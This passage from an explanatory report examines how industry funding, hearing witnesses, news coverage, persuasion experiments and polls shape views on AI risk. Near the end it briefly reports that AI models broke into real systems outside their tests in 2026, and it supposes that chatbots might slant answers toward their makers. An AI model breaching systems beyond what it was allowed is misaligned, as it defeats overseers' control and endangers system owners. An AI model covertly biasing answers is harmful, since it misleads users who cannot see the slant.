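The federal bill would help less with some of the disputes at OpenAI. Cunningham's concern was about economic research, which doesn't obviously involve a danger to public health or safety. Korbak says he lost his job over conversations with METR, but laws of this kind mainly protect reports to managers, regulators and Congress. A researcher who warns an independent evaluator, or posts on X as Coxon did, would probably still depend on the employer's tolerance.

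## Company money in universities, and who is heard in hearings and news

University researchers can publish without an AI company's permission, so they could tell the public what company employees cannot. But many take company money, and few universities can afford to build the systems they want to study. To be heard, researchers also need a senator to invite them to a hearing or a reporter to interview them. Money and access can therefore affect what the public learns about expert opinion on AI risk.

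### Who pays for the research

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants or awards from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They also looked for any other financial tie, such as a past job, an internship or a graduate fellowship. The title plays on Project Whitecoat, the tobacco industry's covert recruitment of scientists.

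They could not find enough information about many professors, and left those professors out of the percentages. The middle column below shows the range of possible percentages with them included. The lower figure assumes that none of them had company funding, and the higher figure assumes that all of them did.

| Professors | Direct company funding, where known | Possible range | Any financial tie, where known |
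|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29–73% | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 36–74% | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39–71% | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 97% figure covers only 33 people and counts anyone who once spent a summer at Google. Direct funding was no more common among professors who wrote about ethics than among AI professors in general, so these figures are not evidence that companies singled out their likely critics.

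Companies were also prominent at academic events. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for one of these companies.

Universities have also fallen behind companies in what they can build. MIT Sloan describes a 2023 paper in *Science* in which Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured how far AI research had moved into industry. In 2020, almost 70% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took industry jobs, up from 21% in 2004. Companies had a co-author on 38% of papers at leading AI conferences that year, up from 22% in 2000. They built 96% of the largest models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. American government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, the same amount Google's parent company spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

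Newer figures show that companies build almost all notable AI models but publish a smaller share of the research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 87 notable models from companies in 2025, one from a university and five from collaborations. Universities produced 68% of AI publications in 2024, and the number of company papers among the 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

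The companies are probably still interested in research, but they have more reason to keep it to themselves now that it is worth so much money, and they can announce results on their own websites. In 2025, developers released 80 of 95 notable models without their training code. A professor who wants to know whether a frontier model deceives its users therefore has to study a product that a company controls. The company can offer closer access, but as Abdalla and Abdalla point out, researchers who accept it take on a conflict of interest.

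### Why a tie does not prove bias

A company may fund a professor because it already likes the professor's work. In that case the money hasn't changed the professor's mind, though it may pay for more papers that the company likes. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Companies may pick the best researchers, who attract many offers, or their money may buy the computing power that makes a paper impressive.

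Some researchers with ties to industry publish results that companies dislike. Timnit Gebru was working at Microsoft in 2018 when she and the academic Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial face recognition systems had racial and gender biases.

It isn't obvious which way company money would push academics on catastrophic risk. A professor hoping for a grant from Nvidia might play down the danger, while one hoping for a grant from Anthropic might emphasise it. Funding might also sway researchers who depend on foundations that fear catastrophe.

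Company money is more likely to affect which questions researchers ask than which answers they give, as it did when tobacco companies funded biochemistry research. A professor can spend years writing honest papers on making AI more efficient without asking whether companies should build it.

Abdalla and Abdalla do not accuse technology companies of planning this, because they have no internal company files like those from the tobacco lawsuits. But a former employee in Google's policy and public relations department described deliberately using a professor to influence policy. Google has itself questioned research because of who paid for it, when a group funded by its rival Oracle criticised the company.

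A good test would compare professors who narrowly won a company grant with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar beforehand, so if the winners later wrote less about the dangers of AI, the money would be the likely reason. The companies would need to share their applicant lists.

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, compared how openly university and company researchers report their work. They used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024 for seven things that help others repeat an experiment, such as shared code. They then compared the two groups on each item, for each conference and year. University papers did better in 177 comparisons, papers with a company author did better in 200, and one was a tie, which is close to what chance would produce.

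So company researchers do not seem more secretive in the papers they publish. But companies may now publish only what they are happy to share, an explanation Coakley and colleagues consider. The comparison also doesn't cover papers that companies held back, or show whether professors with company grants reach different conclusions.

Readers can't take industry ties into account if they don't know about them. In a neighbouring field, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of prominent papers had discernible ties to industry, but only one in five disclosed any. When the researchers also counted the ties of reviewers and editors, only one paper in five was likely to have been independent of industry at every stage. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes authors who disclosed company funding but declared no competing interests.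 They probably no longer saw the money as a competing interest.

### What AI researchers say about catastrophe

If working for companies led researchers to play down catastrophic risk, we might expect company researchers to give lower estimates than university researchers. The best-known estimates come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them answered a question about the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4% for the risk within 100 years.

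These figures combine researchers from universities and companies, so they can't show whether the two groups differ. A smaller survey, Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), comes a little closer because it sorted answers by career on one question, but that question was about when the world should build AGI, not how dangerous AGI would be. Field also found that many experts highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. That could explain part of the disagreement without money being involved. Or the people who read about those ideas may have already been worried.

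Even a clear difference between the views of university and company researchers on AI risk would be hard to interpret. Some researchers who fear AI refuse to work for the companies that build it, and others join those companies to make it safer. Either choice would change the average view in each group even if no one changed their mind.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that the industry leaders Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have mentioned risks of about 10–25%, well above the median researcher's 5%. These figures count against the view that a stake in AI always makes people complacent, but are easier to reconcile with the view that such warnings help the companies.

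Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. The audience at a public Harvard event on AI's existential risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5% when asked nearly the same question beforehand. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried about extinction already. The 2023 survey had a much broader sample, but it is three years old, and AI has improved a lot since. In March 2026, the mean estimate on the forecasting website Metaculus was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about three percentage points. Those forecasters are not necessarily AI researchers, and their question left out futures in which people survive but lose control.

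### Who testifies to Congress

Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* examines the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach, who thinks AI's abilities are greatly exaggerated, went through 15 hours of testimony and grouped the statements by theme.

She writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", and puts the industry's share at ten of sixteen. Her own list of witnesses does not support this. Of the 21 people on it, eight represented technology companies. Another five had some past or present connection to the industry, such as William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and came to criticise it. Even with those five included, the total is 13 of 21, or 62%.

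Companies were more dominant at the first three hearings, which mattered most because they dealt with general rules for AI. Five of the nine witnesses were executives of OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft, and the other four were professors. No listed witness at any of the hearings represented a trade union, although senators were discussing a technology that might replace many workers.

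Leach identifies three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in line with American values. She shows how people stated the first idea with more certainty as it spread. At the first hearing, Altman said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not do this. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, included curing cancer in a list of AI's "enormously productive uses".

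The idea that AI is inevitable affected which remedies senators took seriously. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told them that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal said of proposals to pause development, "I don't think it's going to happen." IBM's Christina Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In Leach's view, senators who believed that AI was inevitable had no reason to consider slowing it down or limiting the companies' power.

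Her quotations show that senators and executives talked alike, but not that the senators learned to talk that way from the executives. Booker made his remark at the first hearing, before Dally made his at the third. Senators also knew of the alternative. Two of the professors who testified, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause, and Blumenthal mentioned that experts wanted one. He may have rejected the idea because he saw no way to get the votes.

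Not all the industry witnesses asked for weak rules, since Altman called for licensing at the first hearing. Russell told senators that AGI might be worth $14 quadrillion, though he is one of the industry's strongest critics.

The last of the six hearings, whose witnesses included former insiders from OpenAI and Google, is a partial test of whether the choice of witnesses matters. If the same senators asked about stricter remedies there than they had before, it probably does. If they asked the same questions as before, they had probably made up their minds.

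### Which dangers the news reports

Most people never watch a Senate hearing, so they depend on reporters to choose which dangers to cover. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, compared coverage in six countries. They collected 31,252 English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024 and used a language model to find the 12,385 that reported harm. The model then sorted the harms into seven categories, and its labels closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 300.

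The table shows what share of these articles reported each of four kinds of harm. One article can report several.

| Country | Social, economic or environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination or toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
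| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

Loss of control belongs to a fifth category, the failures and limitations of AI systems. This category appeared in 20.0% of the American articles and 21.4% of the Israeli ones, and less often in the other four countries. It also includes ordinary unreliability, such as safeguards that users can easily get around, so the share of articles about loss of control must be smaller. Readers in all six countries therefore saw more about jobs, fraud and fake videos than about loss of control.

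The researchers also sorted 7,893 American articles by the political leaning of the outlet, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-leaning outlets reported social, economic or environmental harm in 25.7% of their articles, compared with 36.7% for left-leaning outlets. Right-leaning outlets more often reported malicious use (43.1% against 36.2%) and discrimination or toxic content (36.1% against 24.9%).

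Outlets on the right and left both covered discrimination by AI, but they focused on different victims. Those on the right complained that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots were unfair to conservatives. Those on the left reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on a pregnant Black woman whom police arrested after a face recognition error. On malicious use, the right feared that the government would "make AI woke" and the left feared that extremists would use AI to spread conspiracy theories, so readers of either could conclude that AI was dangerous in the hands of their political opponents.

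News coverage of catastrophic AI risk did not split along the party lines of 2026. When right-leaning outlets wrote about AI failures, they concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards. This comparison rests on examples the researchers noticed rather than on counts, and the right-leaning group had only about 460 articles. The sample also ends almost two years before Trump called fears of AI a hoax, so right-leaning outlets may have changed their emphasis since.

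A companion study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), found that coverage varied more with an outlet's political leaning in Europe than elsewhere, although centre-left and centre-right outlets there covered similar risks. These two groups were also similar in the American sample, where social, economic or environmental harm appeared in 37.7% of centre-left articles and 40.2% of centre-right ones.

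Outlets differ in which dangers they report. It is harder to say whether some report more danger than others, because Allaham and colleagues calculated their percentages only from articles that already mentioned a harm. A newspaper that published ten alarming articles and one that published a thousand would have the same percentages if they reported the same mix of harms. About 40% of the AI articles they collected reported a harm. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) cites an earlier study in which 47% of articles centred on AI explicitly discussed risks, but neither figure compares outlets. The six-country study also left out articles behind paywalls, so subscribers to some leading newspapers may have read a different mix.

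*Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (Hansen, 2026) examined how Fox News had discussed AI risk since the release of ChatGPT. It found that Fox presented the risk mainly as a Chinese threat to the nation, as overreach by "the Left", and as something individuals should deal with themselves. If the danger is China or the Left, a law requiring American companies to test their models does not seem like much of an answer. Hansen calls this framing a "red-techno scare", after the anti-communist scares of the past.

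This fits what Allaham and colleagues found in other right-leaning outlets. Hansen openly argues for a different way of talking about AI. A close reading like this can show what viewers heard, but not whether they believed it or what they would have thought without Fox.

News coverage also depends on what companies choose to announce. *An industry-led debate*, the Reuters Institute's 2018 study of British coverage of AI, found that nearly 60% of articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. The study predates ChatGPT, and the share may be different now that reporters also cover AI's effects on elections, jobs and electricity bills. Research cited in *Setting the AI Agenda* found that Canada's mainstream media were reluctant to cover controversies over AI, and that coverage of generative AI rose and fell with major breakthroughs and policy debates. Companies usually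 decide when to reveal a breakthrough, so they have some control over when reporters write about AI.

Reporters do cover the argument over whether to slow AI development. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They identified whether to slow AI development or speed it up as a central moral debate, so slowing down, the remedy Blumenthal dismissed in the Senate, was still getting attention elsewhere.

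Companies also announce alarming results, such as the attack on encryption that Anthropic's models found, so coverage that relies on company announcements is not always reassuring.

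## What experiments and polls show about effects on belief

To test whether messages about AI change minds, researchers can check whether people's opinions shift just after they read a message, whether the shift remains weeks later, or whether the readers change which policies and candidates they support.

Immediate shifts in opinion are the easiest to find. A researcher pays people to read an article, keeps rival articles away from them and asks for their opinion a minute later. If Zaller is right that people answer from whatever comes to mind, an article about AI and job losses will affect their answers even if it has not changed their settled views. Some will also guess what the researcher hopes to hear. By the following week they have read other things, and on election day they choose between candidates who differ on much more than AI.

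### What reading about AI does

In May 2024, researchers gave about 3,000 Americans a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of about 400 words, which described either the benefits or the harms AI could bring to medicine, policing and schools. Everyone rated AI's future effects on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life from 1 to 7. Those who read about benefits gave ratings 0.40 points higher than people who read no article, and those who read about harms gave ratings 0.80 points lower. The benefits article also raised support for developing AI further by 0.24 points, while the harms article lowered it by 0.67.

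Opinions about regulation changed less. People who read about risks rated federal regulation only 0.21 points more important, and the article about benefits had no clear effect on that rating.

The way the researchers excluded participants may have distorted these results. They removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the comparison group had no article to read, so its impatient members stayed in. That group ended up with 1,330 people, against 829 and 877 in the others. Some of the measured difference may therefore be due to the article groups having a larger share of patient people.

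Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found a similar pattern among 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI saves energy, and others read that it uses as much energy as whole countries. Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Those who read neither message were slightly optimistic, with an average rating of 8.5. The good news raised the rating by 20.5 points, and the bad news lowered it by 29.4. Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies, measured on a scale of the same length, rose by only 5.4 points after the bad news. It fell by 4.2 points after the good news, but that drop could have been due to chance.

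The two experiments used different scales, so the table shows each change as a share of its scale's full range.

| What people read | Change in how good they thought AI's effects would be | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits in general | +6.7% | No clear change |
| AI's risks in general | −13.3% | +3.5% |
| AI's environmental benefits | +10.3% | −2.1% (may be chance) |
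| AI's environmental costs | −14.7% | +2.7% |

In both experiments, bad news changed beliefs about AI more than good news did, and support for regulation changed at most about a quarter as much as beliefs. Many people already wanted regulation, so support had less room to rise. Also, people may accept that AI uses a lot of electricity and still doubt that a new law would help.

A message can change policy views considerably when it is about the policy itself. Brodeur and his colleagues gave people good news about energy savings in buildings, which raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points. An advertisement about a particular bill might likewise change views more than one about AI in general.

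Brodeur and colleagues also told some readers the message came from a scientist and others that it came from a journalist, which made almost no difference. But both are fairly respectable messengers, so the result does not show that people would ignore the name of an AI company or a super PAC. Sponsors who hide behind influencers evidently think their own names would matter.

Critics of AI companies often object to language that makes software sound human. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language changes opinions. They gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of neutral explanation, in which AI systems either "think and make the decisions they do" or have mechanisms that nobody fully understands. The two groups gave similar answers about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control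 of it and whether it will replace workers. The wording may still affect people who see it every day for years.

Another 97 people read excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI. Hou and colleagues compared their answers from before and after the reading. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one explanation predicts the data than another. The answers about whether AI is good or bad for society were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had shifted than if they had not. The Bayes factor for a loss of confidence in safety testing was 37. The result was inconclusive on whether people might lose control of AI, which is the main subject of warnings about catastrophe.

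These figures measure certainty, so a factor of 147,000 does not mean the shift was large. This analysis also had no comparison group, and the researchers asked different questions about safety testing before and after, so some of that change could come from the questions. They had included the warning text mainly to check whether opinions can move at all in one sitting, and it showed that they can. Ninety-seven people are also too few to reveal a modest change. In Hoes and Gilardi's much larger experiments, headlines about extinction did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe.

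None of these experiments included a follow-up survey of the same people a month later or showed them the opposite message the next day. They are good evidence that a single text can change what people say about AI, but they don't measure how much of the change lasts through a normal week of news.

### Which warnings people find compelling

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 warnings about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw fifteen sets of four warnings and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Warnings about jobs did best, followed by warnings about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

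This method ranks messages against each other and does not measure whether any of them changed a belief. A warning could come last and still persuade people, and the top-ranked warning might only repeat what people already thought. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. One badly received message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the result for the whole mental health theme.

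Trippenbach, who works for the campaign group Seismic Foundation, argues in his paper that AI could cause human extinction. He recommends building public demand for regulation by talking about jobs and children rather than extinction. This is close to what Andrew Ng complained about, although the campaigners have published their reasoning.

They had a reason to want some message to work, but no obvious reason to want to find that their own main fear persuades so few people, so the poor result for existential risk is more believable. They add that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the famous warnings of 2023, while searches for AI regulation rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported on a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. On this evidence, one death that people could picture raised interest in regulation more than two years of statements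 by scientists. Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 may have changed that.

### How much advertising persuades

Researchers have tested political advertising far more thoroughly than messages about AI, and its effects are usually small. The political scientists Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on about 34,000 people in 59 experiments. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points. The effects varied little with who sponsored the advertisement, whether it attacked or praised a candidate, or which party the viewer supported.

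These effects also fade. In 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign let Alan Gerber and three colleagues choose at random when about $2 million of its advertising would start in different parts of the state. The ads strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effect was mostly gone within a week or so.

In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign advertising and visits to voters, and concluded that the average effect on whom people vote for in general elections is zero. They found more persuasion in primaries and ballot measure votes, where voters can't simply follow their party.

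Opinions about AI seem less settled than opinions about presidential candidates, and more like opinions about ballot measures. Most Americans in 2016 had known about Hillary Clinton for decades, while few people have made up their minds about audits of AI developers. This may be why a 400-word article about AI's risks moved beliefs by 13% of the scale, when the average presidential advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by about 1%. The article also contained more information than a 30-second advertisement, and the researchers made sure that people read it, which an AI company can't do when it buys advertising.

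### Opinion while the campaigns ran

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023. It has hardly changed since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

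The jump came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and before the industry or its opponents had spent much on advertising about AI. By mid-2023, scientists and company heads were also warning of extinction, so it is hard to separate the effect of the product from that of the warnings. Both sides have since spent far more. Leading the Future and its nonprofit arm began their campaigns in late 2025, and Coefficient Giving doubled its annual commitments on AI safety, though much of that money pays for research. Neither side's spending has visibly changed Pew's number.

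Other questions got different results. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their own daily lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) notes that this was 11 points higher than in April 2025.

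Part of the disagreement between the polls probably comes from their answer options. Pew and Gallup let people say that they feel both ways, which 37% and 52% did this year, respectively, while Quinnipiac asked them to choose. The questions also differ in whether they ask about feelings, society or the person's own life. People can therefore quote real numbers from Quinnipiac to argue that the public is turning against AI, or from Pew to argue that nothing has changed since 2023.

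The format of a poll question can affect answers more than any message tested in the experiments. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 49% opposed new data centres in their area in a February and March 2026 survey that included a neutral option. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* reports that 65% opposed one in Quinnipiac's March poll.

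Public concern about AI stayed high or rose while the industry spent heavily to reassure people. Young adults, who should be the easiest for TikTok influencers to reach, turned against AI most sharply. In Gallup's surveys, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

Still, the trend alone does not show that the industry's messages failed. To measure their effect, we would need to know what people would have thought without them. Suppose, as an invented example, that concern rises from 50% to 52% during a campaign but would have risen to 56% if nobody had advertised:

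52% − 56% = −4 percentage points

The campaign would have worked quite well, even though concern went up. Likewise, warnings might have raised concern in a year when useful new products would otherwise have lowered it.

Several other things could have pushed opinion against AI, most obviously worry about jobs. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among young adults, the figure rose by 13 points. Electricity prices are another possible cause. In Quinnipiac's poll, 72% of data centre opponents mentioned them, and in the Annenberg survey only 14% of respondents expected AI to have a good effect on household utility costs.

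People also had new reasons to worry about control. In the summer of 2026, companies disclosed that AI models had broken into real systems outside their tests, and in July more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for ways to slow development. Coxon resigned in September. These events came too late to explain the increase that Quinnipiac measured in March, but they could explain later changes. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October. More people than before worried that AI was moving too fast, as we would expect if the incidents and warnings had an effect. But the survey also found sharp rises, driven by young adults, in the belief that AI will harm the environment and school education. The break-ins and Coxon's resignation had nothing to do with schools, so something else probably contributed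 to the rise in concern about education.

Before the summer, most people polled already thought AI was moving too fast. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of Pew's respondents in February said AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, 64% told AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation, that it was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). These similar results don't establish that opinion stayed the same over the summer, because the two pollsters worded their questions differently and 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure.

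Polls of this size would also miss a realistic advertising effect. AP-NORC questioned 2,140 people, and its margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. If an AI advertisement moved opinion by 0.7 points, as the presidential advertisements did, researchers would need about 80,000 people who had seen it and 80,000 who had not to detect the effect reliably. The $10 million national campaign that Leading the Future announced in November 2025 comes to about four cents per American adult, which is too little to expect a change in a national poll.

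Campaigners could measure the effect of their advertisements more cheaply by copying the experiment Gerber's team ran in Texas. Build American AI, for example, could choose at random which cities see its advertisements first, and pollsters could survey people in all the cities before, during and a month after that first run. Comparing the cities would show how much the advertisements changed people's views and how long the change lasted. Groups with tens of millions of dollars can easily afford this. Some may have done it privately, and a group that found no effect would have little reason to tell its donors.

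### Is AI risk becoming a party issue?

Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats did. The table compares the parties on several questions. The Pew figures come from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025).

| Opinion | Survey | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew, 2023 | 46% | 59% |
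| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew, June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | Pew, March 2025 | 36% | 54% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% |
| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% |

Between 2023 and 2025, concern about AI fell by nine points among Republicans and rose by five among Democrats. During that time, Trump returned to office and made AI dominance a national goal, so this looks like voters following their political leaders. Republicans' and Democrats' opinions of AI companies also seem to have diverged since 2024, when they were roughly the same, according to an Axios Harris poll cited by The Washington Times (2026).

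Other explanations also fit. Democrats may worry more about any technology when Trump is in charge of regulating it. Many saw the heads of technology companies at his inauguration and may have formed an opinion without waiting for Democratic leaders to take a position. Trust in "the US" to regulate AI is also partly trust in whoever is president, so the 18-point gap on that question may have little to do with AI.

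Democrats and Republicans differed on AI regulation before the current campaigns began. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected local officials in 2022, before ChatGPT, and 504 in 2023. In 2022, 75% of the Democrats and 43% of the Republicans agreed that the government should regulate AI. National leaders had said little about the subject by then, so these officials were probably applying their general views on regulation. In 2023 the figures were 84% and 68%, which halved the gap. Officials from the two parties had similar expectations of AI's effects and disagreed mainly about how the government should respond.

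Republican voters have not simply adopted the administration's view either. In the AP-NORC survey that began ten days after Trump called fears of AI a hoax, 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. Labow does not give an earlier figure for the same question, so the share may have been higher a month earlier. Similar shares of both parties told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, the largest fall in any political group.

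Many people do not yet associate AI with a party. When AP-NORC asked adults which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, and it probably reflects feelings about Trump and Harris more than about AI.

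Political leanings seem to matter less in a seven-country experiment. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in countries including the United States and China to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, who would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. People on the left and right made similar choices, while those who saw AI as risky preferred safety more strongly. The preference for safety was clear in every country except China, where it was weaker and could have been due to chance. The results by ideology combine all seven countries, so a left-right divide that exists only in the United States might not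 show up.

An experiment could test whether American voters take cues on AI from their leaders. Researchers would describe the same safety law to everyone, tell some people that Trump supports it, tell others that he opposes it, and not mention him to the rest. Hatz and colleagues cite research on other polarised issues in which people followed their own party's leaders and paid less attention to arguments. If that also happens with AI, a short statement from a president could change more opinions than a year of advertising. In Zaller's model, well-informed people divide along party lines first, so pollsters could look for an early sign of cue-taking by comparing people who follow AI news closely with people who don't.

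### Chatbots as a source of opinion

Many Americans can now ask an AI company's own product how dangerous AI is. Gottfried and colleagues report that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from about a third in 2024. Searching for information was one use, at 42%, and 13% used them to get news, while 60% read the AI summaries that appear above search results. ChatGPT had the most users, at 44% of adults, compared with 24% for Google's Gemini and 6% for Anthropic's Claude. Labow reports that 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot in November.

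A conversation with a chatbot may change minds for longer than an advertisement does. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4. The researchers had told the model to argue against the theory, and it answered each person's particular arguments. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. The experiment shows what a chatbot can do when instructed to persuade, but most people who ask ChatGPT about AI are not talking to a model with such instructions.

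Counting chatbot users is much easier than finding out whether chatbots' answers favour the companies that make them. In a fair test, researchers would ask ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and an open model from a company with no stake in the dispute the same questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is, whether SB 1047 was a good bill, and whether OpenAI was right to subpoena its critics. They would need to ask each question in several wordings, because answers vary, and hide the model's name from the people rating the answers.

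The bias could also exaggerate the danger. Claude might do this if it had learned to sound like Anthropic, while ChatGPT could defend OpenAI's lobbying and still warn about AI in general. Even a clear difference would not prove that a company had ordered it, since models learn from public writing about their makers, including the makers' own. But the user would get a slanted answer either way, in a conversation that rivals and reporters can't see.
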